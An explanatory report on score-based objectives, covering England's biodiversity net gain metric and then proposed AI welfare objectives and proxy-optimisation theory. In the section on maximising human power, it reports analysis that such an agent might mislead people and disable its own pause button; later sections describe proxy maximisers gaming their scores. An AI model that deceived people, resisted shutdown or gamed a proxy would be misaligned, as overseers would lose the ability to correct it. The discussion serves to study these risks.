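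The way assessors judge condition may be part of the explanation. Grassland loses marks if scattered scrub or bare ground covers more than 5 per cent of it, although both help support distinctive communities of ground-dwelling animals. A landowner who wants a higher score therefore has a reason to clear the scrub. Duffus and colleagues present this as a risk and don't report anyone doing it. If someone did, it would be an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law, because clearing the scrub to raise the score would damage what the score is meant to measure.

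Marshall and colleagues tested the metric on plants, butterflies and birds at 24 sites across England, covering every broad land habitat except urban land. They compared baseline units with five measures for each group, including the numbers of species, individuals and threatened species. Units correlated with most of the plant measures but with none of the bird or butterfly measures. The correlation with the number of plant species was weak, with each extra unit associated with a 1 per cent increase. The researchers concluded that a 10 per cent gain in units is likely to bring small gains for plants and negligible ones for birds and butterflies, unless someone also manages the land for particular species.

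Plants unsurprisingly did best, since surveyors identify a habitat and judge its condition largely by its vegetation. Animals also depend on what surrounds a field. A dull strip of grass may connect two rich meadows, but the metric does not count that connection. An earlier version included a multiplier for connectivity, but the designers dropped it because users found it difficult to apply.

### What developers promised

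Six English councils required net gain, or at least no net loss, before the national law took effect. The plans that developers submitted to them between January 2020 and February 2021 covered about 6 per cent of England's annual housebuilding and other infrastructure. These plans reduced the area of non-urban habitat by 34 per cent. Developers generally promised to make up for this with smaller areas of better habitat, which the formula allows. The Royal Society's *Nature offset markets policy briefing* (2025) likewise finds that the English scheme does not lead to bigger patches of habitat.

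The formula also affects which habitats landowners create. In *An influential biodiversity market may not direct investment toward habitats of national importance*, Miles, Duffus and colleagues calculated how the unit value of one hectare of cropland would change if its owner turned it into each of 131 combinations of habitat and condition. The land would lose units in 54 cases. A hectare of poor farmed grassland would lose units in 45.

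A farmer who planted native woodland on a hectare of cropland would have no units to sell, because the wood would score less than the cropland it replaced. A hectare of woodland in moderate condition would be worth 6 × 2 = 12 units if it existed now. If it takes 30 years to mature, the yearly discount reduces that to about 4.1, and a difficulty factor of one third reduces it to 1.4. The cropland was worth 2 units, and the 15 per cent uplift for a strategic location would raise the woodland's total only to 1.6.

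The discounts rightly make it expensive to destroy an old wood, because developers must replace it with a much larger area of new planting. But they apply equally to a farmer who wants to plant a wood when nobody has destroyed one. Without the discounts for time and difficulty, 49 of the 54 loss-making changes from cropland would have produced a gain. Starting work five years before the sale would turn just over half of them into gains, but woods and wetlands would still do worse than grassland and scrub.

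Miles and colleagues had no public data on prices or costs, so they couldn't calculate profits. They assumed instead that few landowners would create a habitat that loses units. Early sales are consistent with this assumption. One category of mid-quality grassland, the same kind the imaginary farmer was selling, made up almost half of the habitat area promised in the off-site market.

These figures all describe plans. Gardner, Sheppard and Bullock (2022), in *Why biodiversity net gain requires an ecological permission system*, noted that research on the early schemes had already found governance limitations and delays. The most direct evidence on delivery comes from *Lost Nature* (2024), for which University of Sheffield researchers visited 42 new housing developments in England. They found only about half of the ecological features that planning permissions had required, and about a third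 excluding trees. Those developments predated the 10 per cent rule, so they show how well builders and councils met earlier commitments.

Most of the promised habitat is still on the development sites themselves. Miles and colleagues cite estimates that less than a tenth will be elsewhere. *Small sites, big losses* (Bristol Tree Forum, 2026), a campaign group's analysis of developers' plans, implies a similar share. Developers expected on-site area units across 305 developments to rise from 555.67 to 561.49, a gain of 1.05 per cent. If all the developments owed the full 10 per cent, they would need about 50 more units from elsewhere, or 8 per cent of the final total. Whether the scheme works therefore depends mainly on small green patches among new houses, and on somebody checking them for 30 years.

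### Temple Island

Temple Island is a piece of former industrial land in Bristol where the city council plans homes, offices, a hotel and a conference centre. Bristol Temple Quarter's official project page, *Temple Island*, calls it "derelict brownfield land". It was also open mosaic habitat, a patchwork of bare ground and wild plants that can form on abandoned sites. The metric places this habitat in the high band. The council cleared the site in 2024 and promised to compensate by creating lowland meadow at eight sites in the city's parks.

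In *Apples and pears*, the campaigner Mark Ashdown (2026) compares calculations for these eight sites. The calculated net gain for the same meadows ranges from under 1 per cent to nearly 61 per cent, depending on the version of the metric and the rules applied. The council's consultants used version 3.1 in 2022. In August 2026 the council filed a new proposal that used the statutory metric instead, and three differences between the two account for the change.

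The net gain is the increase in the value of the parks minus the value lost on Temple Island, as a percentage of the value lost. Ashdown's unit totals make it possible to follow the result step by step:

| Calculation | Lost on Temple Island | Parks before | Parks after | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3.1 | 19.32 | 22.74 | 42.24 | 0.9% |
| Temple Island's location scored as low importance | 17.56 | 22.74 | 42.24 | 11% |
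| Existing park grass scored as low importance too | 17.56 | 19.77 | 42.24 | 28% |
| New meadow entered as good, not moderate | 17.56 | 19.77 | about 48 | nearly 61% |

The first two changes come from strategic significance. The consultants had rated Temple Island's location as medium importance, which added 10 per cent to its value, and the parks had received the full 15 per cent. Under the statutory rules, the existing habitat at both loses this uplift, but the planned meadow keeps it. An assessor can therefore rate the same park as low importance when valuing its present grass and high importance when valuing the meadow that will replace it.

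The third change concerns condition. Six of the eight parcels of grass are already in good condition, and the council plans to turn them into a rarer kind of meadow in moderate condition. Version 3.1 allowed this. Ashdown says the statutory tool rejects any fall in condition, so the assessor has to enter "good", even though the management plan filed with the calculation still aims for "moderate".

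Defra's guide supports the main points of this account. Once a local nature recovery strategy is published, assessors must score all existing habitat as low in strategic significance, and only planned habitat that matches the strategy can receive the uplift. The guide also tells assessors to ensure that condition stays the same or improves when they record a change to a more distinctive habitat. The unit totals also fit, since 19.32 is 10 per cent more than 17.56, and 22.74 is 15 per cent more than 19.77.

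None of this shows why the council changed metrics. Ashdown reports that it gave no explanation, and quotes advice from Natural England, the government's conservation agency, against switching in the middle of a project. But a council filing a new proposal in 2026 might reasonably use the current official tool. Whatever the reason, the switch moved the scheme from far below a 10 per cent gain to well above it. More than half of the final 61 per cent depends on a habitat condition that the management plan doesn't aim for.

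The trading rules would have prevented the swap, since they require developers to replace open mosaic habitat with more of the same. But the council applied for permission in December 2022, before the rules became law, so it can create meadow instead. The new calculation uses the statutory metric's valuations without its like-for-like rule.

The uplift for strategic significance is an odd thing to include in a measure of nature, because it exists to steer money towards places where local planners want new habitat. A field's value can change on the day a council publishes its strategy, so *LNRS & Strategic Significance Multiplier Transition*, a guidance page for planners, advises councils to announce the expected date. The official *Statutory biodiversity metric tools and guides version history* also records changes to other values, such as the time assumed for improving blanket bog and wet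 woodland.

### Gains measured against an imagined loss

The choice of baseline can produce a gain even when nobody creates any habitat. In an averted-loss offset, a developer earns credit by protecting habitat that would supposedly have disappeared otherwise. The credit depends on a forecast of that loss, which nobody can check afterwards because the protection changes the outcome.

Suppose a mining company wants to clear a 20-hectare wood and offers to protect another of 100 hectares. Officials assume that without protection, a fifth of the larger wood would be lost in 20 years. On that assumption, 100 hectares in total will remain whether or not the trade goes ahead, so they record no net loss. But if only 4 hectares of the larger wood would have been lost, 116 hectares would have survived without the trade. The company has caused a net loss of 16 hectares while satisfying the rules.

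*Locking in loss* (Maron et al., 2015) found that Australian offset policies assumed, on average, that vegetation was declining more than five times as fast as it recently had been. Even an accurate forecast would have preserved only the existing rate of decline, because "no net loss" in such a scheme means no loss beyond what officials already expect. A forecast that is too pessimistic allows faster decline, and it benefits both the developer who needs credits and the landowner who sells them.

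England's metric mostly avoids this problem by comparing new habitat with what is on the ground now, but this creates an incentive to damage a site before the assessor arrives. To deter one form of this, Defra requires developers to compensate for a felled wood as woodland of high distinctiveness if no evidence of its type and condition remains.

Developers in the United States who fill a wetland have to restore or create another, and for a long time regulators mostly counted acres. This caused trouble because a new pond can have the right area and still do little of what the old marsh did for flood control, water quality or wildlife. In *Count It by Acre or Function* (2001), Turner, Redmond and Zedler found that the acreage of replacement wetlands and how well they functioned could diverge, and that the country was losing wetlands by either measure.

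More elaborate credits have not solved the problem. Miles and colleagues describe rules in the same American market that let a company remove a barrier from a stream and claim credit for the whole area of stream involved, even parts far from the barrier. Removing a barrier earns many credits for a modest benefit, so companies have a strong incentive to do it whether or not a particular stream needs it most.

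### A crude unit or no record at all

The best defence of habitat units is that builders have to survey a field before clearing it and pay more for destroying better habitat. Without a metric, there is often no record of what was lost. Miles and colleagues, who are critical of what the market creates, think the metric works well as a deterrent. In the early-adopting councils, developers mainly cleared degraded pasture and cropland. This is what a working deterrent would produce, but the evidence isn't conclusive, since cheap farmland is an obvious place to build anyway.

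Many of the critics seem to accept this argument. Duffus and colleagues want species surveys alongside the metric and better indicators within it. Bristol Tree Forum has proposed a local tree-replacement standard calibrated to the statutory metric. Its members, like other campaigners, have spent much of 2026 objecting to rules that take land out of the system.

Since 6 August 2026, sites of up to 0.2 hectares have been exempt from the 10 per cent requirement unless the development harms a priority habitat, one on an official list of habitats important for conservation. Temporary developments of up to five years are exempt on the same condition. According to Defra's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026), the government introduced these exemptions to reduce the burden on the smallest builders and on councils, and to concentrate effort on larger developments, where most of the potential benefit lies.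 Developers of smaller projects that are still covered can now buy units elsewhere without first trying to create habitat on the site.

Bristol Tree Forum's own data partly support the government's argument. Sites of 0.2 hectares or less made up 49.5 per cent of the 305 developments but held only 9 per cent of the habitat units. Under the old rules, these sites had a planned on-site loss of 0.25 per cent. Leaving them out raises the average on-site gain from 1.05 to 1.17 per cent without any change to the habitat itself.

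Trees are the main exception. According to the group's totals, canopy covered about 20 per cent of the small sites where assessors recorded whether there were trees, compared with 6 per cent of the larger ones. Ordinary street and garden trees are not a priority habitat, so unless a preservation order or local policy protects them, a builder on an exempt site can fell them without counting or replacing them. Bristol Tree Forum's *Looking at Bristol's development sites* (2026) reports that the exemption covered all 28 full planning applications that Bristol's council validated between 6 and 31 August. That is less than a month in one dense city, so the national share is probably lower.

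*New BNG exemptions come into force amid mounting criticism of evidence base* (2026), from CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, reports that the government's independent advisers called the evidence for the changes "not fit for purpose". The Budget of 28 October brought a larger exemption for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares. *Biodiversity rule changes could unlock London homes, think tank says* (Eichler, 2026) reports the argument for it, which is that scrapping the requirement on such land in London could allow hundreds of thousands of new homes.

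The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) objects that the new exemption applies regardless of what lives on the land. Its *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) gives the example of Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery site now home to 3,200 species. The charity says that about 86 per cent of planning applications claimed an exemption in the scheme's first year, well before either of these changes. More than half of those claims relied on a rule for developments that affect very little habitat. Developers can declare for themselves that they qualify under this rule, and the RSPB believes that many abuse it.

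At the same time, the government is bringing large infrastructure projects into the scheme. Barclays forecasts that this will increase competition for a limited supply of units, according to BusinessGreen's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026). Since August, national planning policy has also discouraged councils from asking for more than 10 per cent. The Lifescape Project's *Lifescape secures significant clarifications from the Government* says that ministers have since confirmed, after a threat of legal action, that councils may still ask for more.

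## What welfare objectives have been proposed for AI?

The human welfare scores proposed for AI differ most in how they would be used. Some would evaluate a finished AI system, some would help a company or government decide whether to use one, and a few would give an AI system something to maximise. An ecologist can test a habitat score by trapping and counting beetles in a field. A human welfare score is harder to check because it has to cover things like friendship and a sense of purpose.

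The mildest proposal is IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for AI developers that the engineers' association IEEE published in 2020. Developers who follow it choose indicators of well-being in areas such as health, work, community and the environment, collect data on the people a system affects, and use the data to improve the system. They report the indicators separately on a dashboard, without weighting them or giving an overall rating.

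### Return on Flourishing

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes making human flourishing, roughly a state in which every part of a person's life is good, a main test of whether AI has succeeded. It divides flourishing into six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being.

Two of the three work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, whose surveys ask people to rate their own lives. They consider surveys too slow and expensive for companies that are adopting AI quickly, so they add proxies from existing records, such as sickness absence, household debt and volunteering. They warn that some of these are ambiguous. More people using a support service may mean that more people are struggling, or that the service has become easier to reach. Divorce rates, which they suggest for relational well-being, are also ambiguous.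 They may fall because marriages are happier or because fewer people can afford to leave.

Biodiversity is one of 15 suggested indicators of planetary well-being. If all 15 counted equally within that dimension, and the six dimensions counted equally in the total, biodiversity would make up one ninetieth of the score. It would also need an index of its own, with the difficulties of a species count or the Living Planet Index. Ruan and colleagues leave open how to combine the indicators, but they do give a formula for the dimensions:

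F = w₁ × physical + w₂ × emotional + w₃ × financial + w₄ × relational + w₅ × spiritual + w₆ × planetary

The weights add up to 1 and represent a society's priorities. The formula is a weighted arithmetic mean, so it allows full compensation. A related formula adds up people's flourishing, with weights that can favour the worst off. Because it is also a sum, gains to some people can offset losses to others.

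To judge a project, they divide the change in F by the resources it uses:

Return on Flourishing = ΔF ÷ C

Because return is a ratio, the project with the highest return may not bring the largest gain. A project that raises F by 2 points for £1 million has twice the return of one that raises it by 10 points for £10 million.

The baseline matters here as much as it does for biodiversity offsets. Ruan and colleagues intend ΔF to measure a project's effect compared with what would have happened without it, but their expanded formula subtracts the earlier F from the later one. Suppose F would have risen from 60 to 63 without a company's new AI system, but rises only to 62 with it. The formula gives a gain of 2, although the system caused a loss of 1. Their plan for company trials avoids this error by introducing the system in some units first and using the others for comparison.

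So far the score is a tool for evaluation and governance. A third formula turns it into a possible training objective:

R = αΠ + βF

Π is whatever an AI system maximises at present, such as profit, engagement or output, and α and β are weights. Ruan and colleagues expect β to approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing (F) comes to dominate. That would also require α to shrink, which the formula doesn't specify. Until then, a large enough rise in profit can offset a fall in flourishing. With both weights at 0.5, a 10-point rise in profit outweighs a 9-point fall in flourishing. The units of Π are also unspecified, so it is unclear how large a rise in Π would offset a given fall in F.

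### A gain of 25 and a loss of 20

Suppose an AI system raises the financial well-being of a company's workers by 25 points and lowers their relational well-being by 20, perhaps because they earn more but now work alone. If nothing else changes and the weights are equal, F rises by (25 − 20) ÷ 6, or 0.83, so the system is a success by this measure.

Ruan and colleagues don't want anyone to approve it on that basis. They would ordinarily approve or expand the use of an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

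1. Its Return on Flourishing is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds under other weights, measures, time horizons and assumptions about what caused the change.
5. The system does at least as well as other feasible designs.

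The imaginary system meets the first condition if its effects are measured against a proper baseline. Whether it meets the second depends on the workers' starting point. If the threshold for relational well-being is 50, the system fails when their score falls from 60 to 40 but not when it falls from 80 to 60. It could fail the fourth condition in either case, because the change in F becomes negative if the weight on relationships rises from 0.167 to above 0.208 and the weight on one of the four unaffected dimensions falls by the same amount.

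Ruan and colleagues also imagine a similar case in which a firm introduces AI across about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but the affected workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This might count as a success in a conventional assessment, but under the five conditions the firm would have to redesign the system, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through better pay, and then test it again.

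The thresholds are in the decision rule, not in F, so they are not in R either. A system trained to maximise R would be rewarded for making the trade of 25 for 20. Ruan and colleagues present their measure "not as a ready-made universal reward function", and they acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the weights or run a field trial. But they also propose embedding flourishing directly in AI systems' objectives. These positions are consistent only if someone builds the thresholds into the training objective, and the paper gives no formula for doing so.

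In a companion paper, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) makes a profile of separate results the main object of evaluation. An institution may combine these results into a single score for a particular decision, but only after disclosing the weights, the time horizon and whose gains and losses count. Ruan also argues that some losses should be beyond compensation, and sets four kinds of floor. They protect basic health and security, people's agency (including freedom from manipulation), minorities who might bear the harm of a generally beneficial programme, and natural systems that money cannot recreate. Institutions may openly trade one dimension against another above the floors, but Ruan restricts the use of gains elsewhere to compensate for losses below them.

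The paper suggests several ways to enforce a floor, including vetoes and steep penalties. A veto is stricter, because a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty. Ruan deliberately gives no equations, arguing that people should settle the value judgements before anyone formalises them. The theory is meant for governance and accounting, and like the joint paper, it rejects the idea of a universal reward function.

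Ruan adds that an AI system can change what people want while it serves them, a problem forest managers don't have. People's choices are therefore weak evidence that the system has made them better off. If a platform makes people crave interacting with it, engagement will rise, and a welfare score based on satisfied preferences could rise too.

### Grading chatbots on seven dimensions

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a working test, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which grades AI models on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. It is for evaluation, though Hilliard and colleagues hope developers will also use it to guide training. The first six dimensions come from Harvard's flourishing research. Hilliard and colleagues added faith because the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture,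 found that active churchgoers tend to flourish. Tyler VanderWeele, who developed the Harvard measure, had treated religious community as a path to flourishing, not a main part of it.

The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three quarters have fixed answers and come largely from professional exams and existing AI tests. The rest are requests for advice, such as what to do after accidentally damaging a neighbour's valuable possession. Other AI models, playing experts in each dimension, judge the advice by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone could act on it. A weighted sum of their answers gives a score from 0 to 100.

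Each dimension receives three scores: one for the fixed-answer questions, one for advice on its own topic, and one for advice on other topics that its judge considers relevant. The dimension's overall score is the geometric mean of these three, and the total is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

OpenAI's o3 came first among 28 models with a total of 72, below the pass mark of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. It scored 88 for finances, 87 for character, 83 for health, 79 for relationships, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning and 43 for faith. Recalculating the total from these scores gives a geometric mean of 71.6, compared with an arithmetic mean of 73.4 and a minimum of 43.

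The geometric mean lets a model make up for poor performance in one dimension with excellence in another, although Hilliard and colleagues say it prevents this. On their figures, if o3's faith score fell from 43 to 30, a rise of about 6 per cent in each of the other six scores would restore its overall score. A model that scored 100 on the other six could match o3 overall with a faith score of just under 10.

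As with Benin's HDI, the choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean makes little difference here because the components are fairly close together. The lowest of o3's scores is about half its highest, and its geometric mean is less than 2 points below its arithmetic mean.

Compensation also occurs at a lower level, where the benchmark takes the arithmetic mean of a model's scores for individual pieces of advice. Advice that encourages harm and refusals to answer both score 0. Nine answers scoring 90 and one that encourages harm therefore average 81, the same as if the model had refused to answer the tenth question.

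The geometric mean can also magnify faults in the test. The fixed-answer questions on character describe two situations and ask which of them involve clear wrongdoing. With four possible answers, random guessing should score about 25 per cent, but 11 of the 28 models did worse. GPT-4o mini scored 6 per cent, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 47. Results so far below chance suggest a problem with the format or the marking more than a lack of moral judgement, especially as GPT-4o mini's advice on character scored 85. GPT-4o mini's total for character was 34, but it would have been about 56 if the model had guessed at random on the fixed-answer questions.

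The benchmark grades single answers and doesn't track the people who might act on them. Hilliard and colleagues note that it would take a long-term study to find out whether anyone flourishes as a result. They had not yet compared the AI judges with human experts, and one of the judges, GPT-4o mini, was also being graded. The benchmark doesn't cover the environmental impact of running the models, so it has no counterpart to planetary well-being.

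### Different values, different scores

Gloo, the technology company behind the benchmark, has since produced a Christian version. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on a revised set of 807 questions and scored the answers in two ways. The general version used broad criteria meant to suit people of many beliefs. For the Christian version, they kept the same questions and arithmetic but told the judges to assess the answers as Christian experts.

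Every model scored 10 to 22 points lower on the Christian version, and the average fell from 78 to 61. The faith score fell most, from 79 to 48, while the health score fell only from 80 to 75. One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical answer suggested keeping a journal, seeing a therapist and letting go of resentment for one's own sake. This answer scored well under the general criteria but poorly under the Christian ones, which favoured an answer that drew on scripture and prayer.

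Scores were lower in the Christian version, as expected when judges look for Christian reasoning and don't find it, but the ranking also changed. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 tied for first in the general version with 85 points and fell to a tie for eighth in the Christian one with 63. Qwen3 rose from a tie for sixth to first. Developers might therefore train a model differently depending on which version they wanted it to do well on.

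Changing the questions also moved the scores. Five models took both the 2025 test and the revised one:

| Model | General version, 2025 | Revised general version | Christian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72 | 84 | 67 |
| o4-mini | 66 | 78 | 62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59 | 74 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55 | 68 | 53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 65 | 51 |

All five gained between 12 and 15 points under the revised general version, probably because the test changed. A panel of experts had found that fixed-answer questions were poorly suited to assessing faith and character, and the revision cut the share of such questions from more than three quarters to 43 per cent. A reader who compared the two sets of results without knowing this might conclude that AI had become much better for people within months, much as Ohio's rivers seemed to collapse when the state changed its standards. The revised scores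 date from December 2025 and don't cover today's leading models.

Skytland and colleagues publish each model's total score but share the breakdown only with researchers they have vetted, because developers might otherwise train their models to do well on particular parts of the test. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents most readers from doing the calculation that revealed o3's weak faith score.

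### Doubts about a single objective

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also want AI to help people flourish, but they distrust any single measure of flourishing. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out a research agenda for both training and evaluation. They argue that preventing harm, the aim of most AI safety work, is necessary but not enough, because a chatbot can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or make them dependent on it.

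They warn against systems that steer people in hidden ways or treat well-being as "a single objective to maximize". Philosophers and cultures disagree about what a good life is, and what helps a child flourish may not help an adult. A system trained to raise one proxy, such as happiness or productivity, could distort the lives it was meant to improve, because a good life may include struggle, moral conflict and sometimes suffering. They also object to experts or companies choosing the goal for everyone, and would let users and communities decide what a system should help them achieve.

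One technical option is to train for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness with separate rewards, without merging them into one number. This keeps the components visible but doesn't avoid the trade-off between them. When one answer is more honest and another more comforting, the system must still choose one, so its training must somehow settle how much added comfort justifies a given loss of honesty.

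Laukkonen and colleagues also want evaluations that follow people over time, to see whether an AI system helps them develop skills or makes them dependent on it. Such studies are slow, so the group suggests short-term signs that might predict the long-term result, such as a person's sense of autonomy and competence. These signs are proxies too, and a system trained to raise them could learn to make people feel competent without teaching them anything. The paper's abstract uses the phrase "maximizing human flourishing", so Laukkonen and colleagues object more to narrow or imposed versions of the goal than to optimisation.

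### Maximising human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a formula for an AI agent's objective. It measures how much people are able to do, not how well their lives are going. They regard the ability to pursue many different goals as essential to well-being, and they hope that an agent with this objective would be less likely to take power away from people. The agent doesn't try to work out what anyone wants, because preferences change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

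For each person, the agent considers a wide range of possible goals and estimates the probability V that the person could achieve each one. It then calculates:

X = Σ V^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2 in their experiment. At that value, a person who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has an X of 2. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has an X of 4 × (1/2)², or 1.

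With their preferred settings, the score for a whole population at one moment is:

U = −(Σ 1/X)^η

The sum runs over people. The exponent η, slightly above 1, discourages the agent from giving people a lot of power at one time and little at another, but it doesn't affect comparisons within a single moment. For a fixed group of people, the formula ranks outcomes in the same order as the harmonic mean of X, which penalizes low values much more heavily than the geometric mean does.

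Heitzig and Potham chose this form to protect a person's last choice between two options. If two people each have an X of 2, the sum of 1/X is 1. If one of them drops to an X of 1, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so no gain in the other's power can offset the loss by bringing the total back down to 1.

But this protection works only when one other person gains. With three people at an X of 2, the sum is 1.5. If one drops to 1 while the other two rise to 5, the sum is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.4, and the agent prefers the change. A stricter exponent on X would require more people to gain, but a large population could still contain enough of them. Even a formula designed to protect individuals can therefore sacrifice one person's last choice if enough others benefit.

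The agent maximises this objective only softly, so it usually picks the best action but sometimes picks another. At the experiment's setting, it is 32 times as likely to pick an action with an expected score of −1 as one with an expected score of −2. Soft maximisation leaves room for exploration and is a precaution in case the formula has missed some important aspect of power, which full maximisation might push to a harmful extreme.

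The experiment used a small grid with one simulated person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way without information about where the person wanted to go. Because the grid had only one person, the experiment could not test how the formula divides power between people.

Heitzig and Potham worked through simple situations on paper and found that an agent pursuing their proposed objective might mislead people about how others will act if the false beliefs led to better overall results. It might even disable its own pause button if it considered itself very useful to people. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people and for thorough red-teaming, in which independent researchers try to make the approach fail.

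## What happens when a machine maximises an incomplete or weighted score?

Any formula for human welfare leaves something out. Ruan and colleagues' flourishing score has six dimensions, and a critic could propose a seventh, such as political freedom. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission does lasting damage.

In one model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot can change them. The person gives the robot a proxy that covers only some of these attributes. The model assumes that more of any attribute is better if nothing else changes, and that the robot raises the proxy as high as it can. It also assumes that the attributes compete for shared resources, so once those run out, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

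If the robot ever settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute further and use the freed resources to raise something the proxy does count. That would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

### A budget of 12

Suppose a city divides 12 units of money between health care (a), schools (b) and parks (c). The true value of a budget is √a + √b + √c, so the first unit spent on each service does more good than the tenth. A machine sets the budget to maximise a proxy, √a + √b, which leaves out parks. The last column shows the true value if logarithms replace the square roots.

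| Health care, schools, parks | Proxy | True value (roots) | True value (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2 | 5.16 | 2.30 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 | 3.91 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 4.86 | 5.31 | 1.94 |
| 5.99, 5.99, 0.02 | 4.89 | 5.04 | −0.33 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | no lower limit |

If a city starts by spending nearly everything on parks, the machine helps at first by moving money to health care and schools, which need it more. It stops helping once all three have 4. Going on to 6 each for health care and schools and 0 for parks raises the proxy from 4 to 4.9 but cuts the true value from 6 to 4.9. With logarithms, the same move adds at most 0.81 for health care and schools together, while the loss from parks grows without limit as their budget approaches zero.

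Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of the unlimited loss: under two conditions, a robot maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level, however it searches. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, which tends to be true when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less and less relative to what must be given up for it. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

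In the paper's example, a website ranks posts, and its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises this proxy, total value rises, levels off and then falls steeply. Total value also ends up falling with any other pair of attributes as the proxy.

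In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth thinks this result explains less than it seems to. The outcome depends heavily on how far the missing attribute can fall. Spending on parks can't go below zero, so with square roots the worst outcome is 4.90. That is a loss for a city that started at 6, but a gain for one that started at a true value of 3 because it had spent only 3 of its 12 units, one on each service. The condition also excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can clearly do harm in those cases too.

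Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. The city at 4, 4, 4 meets it, since no budget without parks is worth more than 4.90, but the city at 1, 1, 1 does not. Whether a welfare objective meets this condition is a more useful question than whether the loss is unlimited, because many people would reject any future without friendship or political freedom, however healthy and rich everyone was. Like the original theorem, though, Neth's argument concerns the long run and does not show how soon the harm arrives.

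A score that omits nothing can also go wrong. Suppose the city's proxy is a weighted sum, 0.34a + 0.33b + 0.33c, which equals 4 at 4, 4, 4. The machine can raise the proxy to 4.08 by spending all 12 units on health care, but the true value then falls to 3.46. Weighting health care just 0.01 higher than the other services is enough to close every school and park. Economists call this a corner solution. It depends on each unit of a service costing the same as the last, and if costs rise steeply, the machine will stop before it has moved everything into health care. Ruan and colleagues' score is a weighted sum of this kind. An equally weighted geometric mean would have kept the city at 4, 4, 4.

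### Hold it still, or keep changing the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the machine could leave every attribute missing from the proxy as it found it. If spending on parks must stay at 4, the machine can't raise the proxy above 4 and does no harm. But the rule also blocks useful changes. In the city that starts with 1 unit for health care, 1 for schools and 10 for parks, parks would keep their 10 units, and health care and schools would never get the money they need.

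Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. At 1, 1, 10, a small increase in spending on health care or schools adds value at a rate of 0.5 per unit, compared with 0.16 for parks, so the proxy should cover health care and schools. At 4, 4, 4, all three rates are 0.25, and the person should stop or choose a new proxy. The guarantee of improvement holds only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot can waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The two remedies can be combined by having the proxy cover the most and least valuable attributes at each step while the robot holds the rest constant. This eventually reaches the best possible state.

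Neth objects that a person would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. As a fallback, Neth considers stopping the machine whenever things seem to be getting worse, then looking for a better proxy. This only requires people to judge whether things are getting better or worse, but it also requires a machine that lets them switch it off.

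### Rare, enormous errors

A proxy that covers everything may still contain errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the effect of searching harder for a high score then depends largely on how often those errors are enormous. In a simplified case, the same search can help, stop helping or do harm.

Suppose a machine produces a number of candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. True quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer makes one of three kinds of error:

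- Ordinary errors follow an independent bell curve with the same spread as quality.
- Rare, huge errors affect one answer in a thousand, which gets an undeserved bonus of between 100 and 1,000 points. The scorer grades the others perfectly.
- Rare, huge and harmful errors work in the same way, but the answers that get the bonus all have a quality of −5.

The table gives the average true quality of the answer the machine keeps.

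| Candidates | Ordinary errors | Rare, huge errors | Rare, huge and harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

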